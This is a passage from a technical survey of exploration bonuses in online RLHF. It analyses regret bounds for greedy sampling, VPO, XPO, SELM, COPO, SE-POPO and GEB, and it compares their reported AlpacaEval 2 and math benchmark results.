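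Greedy sampling has the better bound for numerical rewards and Bradley-Terry labels when e^(2/β) · log T is below d. At T = 10,000, d must exceed 68 at β = 1, about 500 at β = 0.5 and 4.5 billion at β = 0.1. So for the penalties developers use, a bonus nearly always has the better proved bound, provided the bonus can be computed.

Wang and colleagues compared greedy sampling with KL-UCB on a small problem with three prompts, three responses and five candidate reward functions. They ran 5,000 rounds with numerical rewards, varying β from 2 down to 0.0005. Greedy sampling had much lower regret under strong and moderate penalties, and KL-UCB did better under the weakest ones. With only nine prompt-response pairs, d is at most about 9 log T, so KL-UCB has the smaller regret bound once β falls below about 0.9. Greedy sampling's lead at moderate penalties suggests that the e^(2/β) factor in its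 bound greatly overstates its regret on easy problems.

### Judging only the top-ranked response

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, proves that a different kind of regret, top-response regret, stays below a constant however long training runs. In each round, it is the true reward of the best response minus the true reward of the response that the fitted reward function ranks first. The algorithm here still draws both responses at random from the current policy, but top-response regret does not measure their quality. This measure suits a developer who will use the reward model to pick the best of several outputs.

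Suppose that the reference policy produces two responses equally often, one has a reward 1/2 higher than the other, and β is 0.05. If the algorithm estimates the gap as 0.1, it ranks the responses correctly and its top-response regret is zero. But its policy produces the better response 88 per cent of the time, compared with 99.995 per cent under the best policy, so its regularised regret is 0.04 per round.

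Top-response regret can stop growing only if near-ties are impossible. When two responses differ by 0.01, an algorithm needs tens of thousands of labels to tell which is better, and it may choose the wrong one until then. Kang assumes that the best response to almost every prompt beats every alternative by at least some fixed gap. The algorithm then chooses a wrong top response only if its fitted reward function is wrong by at least a fixed amount, and the probability that such a function still fits best after t labels falls roughly as e^(−ct). These probabilities have a finite sum over an infinite run, about 9.5 when c = 0.1.

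The rate c is proportional to e^(−8B/β), where B is the largest absolute value of a reward after centring under the reference policy. With B = 1, the bound on total regret therefore contains a factor of about 3,000 at β = 1 and 5 × 10³⁴ at β = 0.1. This factor comes from transferring errors between the current policy and the reference policy, so it disappears if both responses always come from the reference policy, as in offline training. Kang proves that top-response regret in that setting falls exponentially with the number of comparisons. These theorems therefore don't show a benefit from collecting comparisons online.

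The gap must exist under every candidate reward function as well as the true one, which is a strong assumption. Kang defends it by arguing that people cannot reliably notice very small differences, but two wordings of the same answer can be equally good, which leaves no gap. The assumption also rules out most continuous families of rewards, such as all linear rewards with weights in some range, because any smooth path from a function that ranks A first to one that ranks B first passes through a tie. A continuous family can satisfy the assumption only if all its members agree on the best response, in which case there is no need to learn which response is best.

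The simulation did not meet this condition either, because its range of linear rewards included one that rated all six responses equally. Kang did ensure that the true reward had a gap, by generating random problems until one had a lead of at least 0.2 on all 20,000 prompts. In 50 runs at each of β = 1, 1/2 and 1/3, total top-response regret levelled off after about 100 rounds.

### When a logarithmic bound is informative

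Xie and colleagues proved that online DPO without a bonus can stay well below the optimum for a number of rounds exponential in 1/β. This is consistent with the greedy bounds, because a bound of e^(2/β) · log T, although logarithmic in T, is larger than T until T is exponential in 1/β. Until then, the bound holds even if the algorithm learns nothing.

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* leaves open whether an exponential factor is necessary. A short calculation for Bradley-Terry labels, not found in any of these papers, suggests that the factor is necessary and that the right exponent is 1/β.

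Let Δ be the error in the estimated reward. The average squared difference in Δ between a response from the current policy and one from the reference policy is at least the variance of Δ under the reference policy. The labels limit this average, so they also limit the variance. The variance under any intermediate policy is larger by at most a factor equal to the largest ratio of that policy's probabilities to the reference's. This ratio is at most e^(1/β) and at most 1/p, where p is the smallest reference probability of any response. So the smaller of e^(1/β) and 1/p can replace e^(2/β) in the bound. The argument needs the second response to come from the reference policy, because the current policy can make a response much rarer than the reference does.

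A two-response example gives a lower bound. The common response has reward 0, and the rare one has reward 1 and reference probability e^(1 − 1/β). The best policy produces the rare response 73 per cent of the time, and its value is about 1.3β higher than the reference policy's. If greedy sampling starts with equal estimates and keeps them until a label contradicts them, a pair with two different responses takes about ½ · e^(1/β − 1) rounds to appear. By then the regret is around 0.24β · e^(1/β), so no bound for this algorithm can avoid a factor of roughly e^(1/β).

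The next table gives this wait for several values of β. The last column shows when the published greedy bound for numerical rewards falls below T. This calculation uses the constants in the proof by Wang and colleagues, with 1,000 candidate functions and δ = 0.05.

| β | Average wait in the hard example | Rounds before the bound is below T |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 8 million |
| 0.2 | 28 | 16 billion |
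| 0.1 | 4,100 | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ |
| 0.05 | 89 million | 3.5 × 10²⁴ |

For rewards between 0 and 1, the upper bounds are informative when β is about 1 or more, because the exponential factor is modest and the policy can't move far enough from the reference to miss much. Even so, the bound at β = 1 falls below T only after about 360,000 rounds, mostly because its constants are loose. Below about β = 0.1, the failure examples are more informative, because they show that greedy sampling can miss a valuable response for longer than any realistic run. The upper bounds describe only what happens after that.

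Most language-model training uses a β in this lower range, but the failure examples also need a reference policy that almost never produces the better response. If the reference policy produces the better of two responses with probability p = 1/100, the factor 1/p is only 100, compared with e²⁰ at β = 0.05. Any single long text has a probability far smaller than 1/100, so a useful bound for language models would have to group responses of similar quality and count how often the reference policy produces one from each group.

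## Whether the bonus makes a language model explore: a theoretical objection and the experiments

A bonus is worth adding to greedy sampling if it makes the model produce rare good responses sooner. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, argue that the usual bonus does not do this. In their analysis, it leaves the learned policies unchanged under the standard KL penalty, and under related penalties it favours responses that the reference policy already gives.

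### How the bonus can vanish

Their Lemma 3.1 compares plain fitting, which minimises ℓ(r, D), with optimistic fitting, which minimises ℓ(r, D) − αJ⋆(r). J⋆(r) is again the best regularised value under the reward r. According to the lemma, both methods lead to the same set of policies once the developer computes the best policy for the fitted reward.

The proof starts from the best value on a prompt, β log Z(x), where Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over reference responses. It then makes the DPO substitution, r = β log(π/π_ref). The exponential turns into π/π_ref, which gives

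β log Z(x) = β log E[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] = β log 1 = 0, with y drawn from π_ref.

The average is 1 because the factors of π_ref cancel and the probabilities under π sum to 1. The bonus is therefore zero for every policy, and only the DPO loss remains.

The algebra is correct, but the substitution drops the term β log Z(x) from the reward. This is harmless in the DPO loss, where the term cancels. But the bonus is the average of that term, so dropping it removes the bonus by assumption.

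Whether the lemma applies therefore depends on how the algorithm fixes the level of the reward, which comparisons can't determine.

- If rewards may shift freely, added constants can raise the bonus without limit, and it gives no reason to prefer one policy to another.
- If every reward function has a best value of zero on every prompt, as the substitution assumes, the lemma holds exactly.
- If rewards average zero under the calibration policy π_cal, as VPO requires, the bonus is −αβ times the average of log(π/π_ref) over responses from π_cal. This depends on the policy, so the lemma does not apply.

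In the two-response example, centring under the reference policy gave the two candidate reward functions best values of 0.156 and 0.0005, so VPO's bonus distinguishes between them. Under the lemma's substitution, both best values are zero. The function that rates the rare response 1/2 higher than the other then gives the rare response a reward of 0.343 instead of 0.4995, and the other response −0.157 instead of −0.0005.

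### Related penalties

Li and colleagues extend the objection to a family of penalties that includes forward KL and the Hellinger distance. With forward KL, a similar substitution turns the bonus into the average of log(π/π_ref) over responses sampled from π_ref. That average is highest when π equals π_ref, so the bonus would pull the policy toward π_ref.

This result also depends on the level of the reward, for a reason not given in the paper. Suppose that rewards average zero under the reference policy. The reference policy's regularised value is then zero, because its average reward and its penalty are both zero. The best value J⋆(r) is therefore at least zero, and it is positive whenever another policy has a higher regularised value. A bonus on J⋆(r) then favours reward functions whose best policy differs from the reference policy, whichever of these penalties the developer uses.

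They claim in Theorem 3.3 that the bonus peaks at the reference policy for a still wider class. They find a point where the slope is zero but do not check that it is a maximum. For the Pearson chi-squared penalty, one of their examples, their formula makes the bonus equal to the average of (π/π_ref)² − 1 over reference responses. This average is lowest at the reference policy, so the theorem fails in that case even without centring.

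Li and colleagues accept that existing algorithms work in practice, and attribute this to "various adaptations and approximations". One of these is SELM (self-exploring language models), which Shenao Zhang and co-authors published in 2024. It subtracts the average reward of reference responses from the value in the bonus. This subtraction has the same effect as VPO's centring with the reference policy as π_cal, though Li and colleagues treat it as an added bias.

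They object that VPO's calibration policy is an ideal object that the developer cannot access. That seems mistaken, because a developer can choose any fixed policy and shift the rewards to average zero under it. Their criticism of the experiments is stronger. Cen and colleagues replaced π_cal with the responses that lost their comparisons, which change as the model trains. The theorem requires a fixed calibration policy that doesn't depend on the algorithm, so the regret bound does not cover those experiments.

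### A different definition of optimism

Li and colleagues also propose a test for bonuses. Let π_s be the mixture of policies that produced the data so far. By their Definition 3.1, a bonus is optimistic if

∂/∂π_s(y|x) [∂(bonus)/∂π(y|x)] < 0.

The inner derivative measures how strongly the bonus pushes up the probability of response y. The condition requires a stronger push for responses that earlier policies rarely produced. Since π_s is hard to compute, the paper uses π_ref instead.

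Their general exploratory bonus (GEB) is a family of bonuses that pass this test. Under the KL penalty, GEB is, up to constants, the average over reference responses of a function u that stays above 1 and decreases as π(y|x) increases. They try three versions, which average −π, 1/π or arctanh(1 − π). Choosing u = 1 − log π gives the bonus that XPO and SELM use, so those algorithms pass the test too.

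GEB has no regret bound, and passing the test does not imply one. The definition concerns only the slope of the bonus, not the labels or the horizon. It also treats each probability as if it could change alone, although the probabilities must add up to one. The two-response example shows why this matters. Let p be the current probability of the rare response, which starts at 0.001, and suppose we compute the average over reference responses exactly.

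| Bonus averages | Value | Slope at p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| −log π | −0.001 log p − 0.999 log(1 − p) | 0 |
| −π | −0.001p − 0.999(1 − p) | 0.998 |
| 1/π | 0.001/p + 0.999/(1 − p) | −999 |

All three bonuses satisfy Definition 3.1, but only −π initially raises the probability of the rare response. The 1/π version lowers it. The calculation does not predict how GEB behaves in training, because Li and colleagues apply the bonus only to sampled responses that lost their comparisons.

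The zero slope for −log π is a practical concern for XPO, and for VPO with the reference policy as π_cal. Their theorems assume that training finds the exact minimum of the loss. But when gradient-based training starts at the reference policy, the bonus has no effect until labels or random noise move the policy, and then it amplifies that movement.

### Regret in simulated bandits

Cen and colleagues measured VPO's regret only in two simulated bandits. One had ten responses and no prompts, with rewards drawn at random between 0 and 1. The other had 50 responses, two-dimensional prompts and rewards linear in ten features. In each round, they collected five comparisons and took 20 optimisation steps instead of finding the exact minimum. A suitable α helped only after about the first 100 rounds.

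These problems need little exploration. In the ten-response bandit, β was 1 and every response had a reference probability of at least 4 per cent, so a policy fitted without the bonus would soon try them all. In the other problem, β was 5. Neither resembles the hard case for greedy sampling, in which β is small and the good response is rare.

Li and colleagues simulated a case closer to this, with 1,000 responses and a best response that the reference policy rarely produced. After 5,000 rounds of 32 comparisons each, DPO had settled on an inferior response, while all three versions of GEB had found the best one. Li and colleagues show the final policies but not the regret.

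### Language models: the early experiments

In most of the language-model experiments, the developer divides a set of prompts among about three rounds, and a reward model labels the answers. The prompts are often the roughly 60,000 in UltraFeedback. Most papers then report a length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where a GPT-4 model compares the answers with those of a fixed model. The score corrects for GPT-4's bias toward long answers.

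In 2024, Cen and colleagues first tried VPO on summarising posts from the TL;DR dataset. A small PaLM 2 model wrote the summaries and a larger one labelled them over 5,000 training steps, with β = 0.1. The win rate against the starting model fluctuated more with α = 0.1 than with α = 0.01. VPO started slowly but later overtook online DPO, and α = 0.1 did better than α = 0.01 in direct comparisons with DPO.

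They also trained Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, for three rounds. VPO's length-controlled win rates were 22.5, 21.8 and 22.2 per cent, compared with 20.5, 22.1 and 22.2 for DPO. VPO was ahead after the first round and level with DPO after the third. The VPO scores come from the better of two procedures for ranking pairs, and the DPO scores come from the SELM paper.

SELM showed the opposite pattern on the same model, scoring 20.5, 21.8 and 24.3 per cent. It was no better than DPO in the first two rounds and about two points ahead after the third. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SELM's final score was 34.7 per cent and DPO's was 33.2.

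### Counting responses

A bonus based on log-probabilities doesn't record which responses the model has already generated. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) address this in *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* with COPO, an algorithm whose bonus depends on how often similar responses have appeared in the data.

Their theory assumes that rewards are linear in d features, with a weight vector of length at most B. Each round maximises an upper confidence bound on the policy's value, which gives

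Regret(T) ≤ C₁ · √T · √((d + log(1/δ))/γ² + 4B²) · √(d · log(1 + T/d)).

C₁ is a constant and γ = 1/(2 + e^B + e^(−B)), so the bound contains a factor of about e^B because the Bradley-Terry curve flattens at its ends. As in KL-UCB, no weight has to grow as √T.

If every prompt-response pair has its own feature, the bonus becomes the average of 1/√(N + λ) over the policy's responses, where N is the number of times a pair has appeared and λ > 0 is a constant. Bai and colleagues present this as an equality, but it is exact only when all the probability is on one pair. Otherwise the average is larger than the confidence term in the theorem.

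Exact counts are of little use for long texts, since the same text rarely appears twice. COPO estimates counts with a small network that takes the language model's internal representation of a response as input. Every time a response appears, the algorithm labels it with a fresh set of random coin flips, each +1 or −1, and trains the network to predict them. The best prediction for a response seen m times is the average of its m labels. The squared entries of this average have a mean of 1/m, so the network's squared output estimates one over the count. For a response seen four times, the estimate would be about 1/4 and the bonus about 1/2. For responses seen only once, the estimate depends on how the network generalises from similar responses.

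On Zephyr-7B, COPO had length-controlled win rates of 26.4, 27.2 and 26.9 per cent over three rounds, well above DPO and SELM. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct it reached 35.5 per cent, about one point above SELM, but SELM had the higher win rate without length control (34.8 per cent against 32.9). Bai and colleagues suggest that the bonus may encourage longer answers because the counting network registers them as new.

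They also varied the exploration weight on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The final scores were 33.8 per cent at α = 0.01, 35.5 at 0.1 and 34.8 at 0.5. With the largest weight, the model produced the most novel responses in the first two rounds, and the bonus then fell in the third.

### SE-POPO, GEB and the size of the gains

Chen and colleagues compared SE-POPO with DPO and XPO on Llama-3-8B-SFT over three rounds. They simplified the bonus because computing its gradient would have required sampling new responses from the changing model throughout training, which was too slow. The simplified version keeps only the part that lowers the probability of the opponent's responses. They prove that the two bonuses differ by at most β/2 times the KL divergence of the reward-maximising policy from the reference. For a small β, the simplified version therefore has nearly the same regret bound.

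SE-POPO scored 40.1 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 38.2 for XPO and 36.1 for DPO. When the reward model used in training judged responses to held-out prompts, the win rates were much closer, at 73.3 per cent for SE-POPO, 73.0 for XPO and 72.4 for DPO. Chen and colleagues consider this second test more realistic, because in practice the same people would supply the training labels and judge the result. They also found that SE-POPO and XPO produced slightly longer answers than DPO, and attribute this to the bonus.

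The next table gives the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores after the third round. The GEB row gives the range over its three versions.

| Algorithm | Model | DPO | With bonus | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPO | Zephyr-7B | 22.2 | 22.2 | Cen and colleagues |
| SELM | Zephyr-7B | 22.2 | 24.3 | Bai and colleagues |
| COPO | Zephyr-7B | 22.2 | 26.9 | Bai and colleagues |
| SELM | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 33.2 | 34.7 | Bai and colleagues |
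| COPO | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 33.2 | 35.5 | Bai and colleagues |
| XPO | Llama-3-8B-SFT | 36.1 | 38.2 | Chen and colleagues |
| SE-POPO | Llama-3-8B-SFT | 36.1 | 40.1 | Chen and colleagues |
| GEB | Llama-3-8B-SFT | 25.7 | 24.9–28.3 | Li and colleagues |

Most bonuses raise the score by one to five points. But DPO scored 36.1 per cent in one study and 25.7 per cent in another, even though both used the same starting model and prompt collection. The studies used different reward models for labelling, and such differences in set-up evidently matter more than the bonus.

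Li and colleagues provide the most direct comparison because they trained all the log-probability methods in one set-up. On held-out prompts, the win rates against the starting model under the KL penalty were as follows.

| Algorithm | Mistral-Instruct-v0.3 | Llama-3-8B-SFT |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 78.4 | 73.1 |
| Bonus without centring | 78.4 | 73.1 |
| VPO | 78.6 | 71.6 |
| SELM | 77.6 | 74.2 |
| XPO | 79.7 | 72.4 |
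| GEB (three versions) | 79.7–81.0 | 74.3–75.0 |

Without centring, the bonus gives exactly the same scores as DPO, as Lemma 3.1 predicts. Li and colleagues say that SELM and XPO have the same bonus, yet XPO scores two points higher on one model and SELM scores two points higher on the other. Gaps of that size can therefore arise from implementation details or chance.

They repeated the DPO and GEB runs five times. On Mistral, DPO averaged 77.5 per cent and the GEB versions 79.6 to 80.6, with standard deviations of about one point. On Llama, DPO averaged 72.9 per cent and the GEB versions 73.9 to 74.6, and the smallest of these gains was not statistically significant. GEB seems to have a real but small advantage over DPO. Without repeated runs of VPO, SELM and XPO, it is unclear whether GEB is better than those methods.

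### Whether exploration explains the gains

A higher score doesn't prove that the model explored more. The bonus lowers the probability of losing responses, which DPO already tends to do, so it could also raise the score by strengthening ordinary preference training. Li and colleagues looked for exploration directly and found that models trained with GEB produced more responses in the last round that were improbable under the reference policy. But the variety of wording barely changed. The share of distinct three-word sequences was 63.5 per cent for DPO and between 63.2 and 64.0 per cent for GEB.

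Their mathematics experiment is stronger evidence, because it uses problems on which exploration should matter. They started with 17,000 problems and removed those that Qwen2.5-7B could solve within two attempts, which left about 12,000. A program checked the answers, so no reward model was involved. After training, they counted a problem as solved if at least one of 16 attempts was correct.

| Test | DPO | GEB (three versions) |
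|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 89.8 | 92.8–93.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 57.8 | 64.6–65.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 23.2 | 28.2–29.5 |

These gains are larger than most on chat prompts, and they are largest on the two harder tests. One would expect this if the bonus helps the model find correct answers it rarely produces. But the comparison includes only DPO, so it does not show whether the bonuses in VPO or XPO would do as well.

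The benchmark scores that Nan and colleagues report come from the version with a surrogate for the explorer that needs less computation, so they do not test ENPO itself.

### The weights used in practice

The experimenters chose their exploration weights mostly by trial.

| Algorithm | Exploration weight | Schedule |
|---|---|---|
| VPO (summarisation) | 0.1 and 0.01 | divided by √(1 + training steps) |
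| SELM | best value from a grid search | not tied to T |
| COPO | 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5 | fixed |
| GEB (chat) | best of five values from 10⁻⁸ to 1 | fixed |

The numbers are not comparable across rows because the bonuses have different scales. In the mathematics experiment alone, the three versions of GEB used weights of 50, 0.05 and 0.000005. Li and colleagues therefore recommend looking at the ratio of the bonus to the main loss. Performance was stable when this ratio was between one in a hundred and one in a million. A larger bonus interfered with learning, and a smaller one made no difference. It is surprising that a bonus one-millionth the size of the loss still helps, which is another reason to doubt that exploration explains all of the gain on chat prompts.

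VPO's schedule lowers the weight during training, which seems to conflict with its theorem's weight of order √T. Averaging the loss in training code can explain the difference, because the anytime rule derived earlier then also lowers the weight, as one over the square root of the number of comparisons. If each step adds the same number of comparisons, the weight falls at the same rate as in Cen and colleagues' schedule. However, they don't derive the schedule from the theorem, and their training steps did not refit all the past data, which the theorem requires.

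The weight in the summarisation experiment was also at least 1,800 times larger than the theoretical value. With L = 10 and M comparisons per step, the anytime rule gives 0.1/√t only if G·d·M is 16,000. At β = 0.1, with rewards between −1 and 1, VPO's worst-case conversion factor G alone is about 5 × 10¹⁰. The larger of the two weights worked better, which suggests that the worst-case G is far too pessimistic for this task.

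None of these studies measured cumulative regret on a language model or tested whether the best weight grows as √T. Zhang and colleagues came closest when they compared √T with a smaller and a larger weight, but they used only one training length, so a constant weight of the same size would have fitted their results equally well.

Regret is hard to measure for a large model because nobody knows the value of the best policy, but that value cancels in the difference in regret between two algorithms. When a reward model supplies the labels, an experimenter could add up the regularised value of each round's policy under that reward model and compare the totals for different weights. Repeating this at several training lengths would test the theorem. If the number of comparisons rises from 10,000 to 40,000, the best constant weight for VPO should double when the loss is a sum and halve when it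 is an average.
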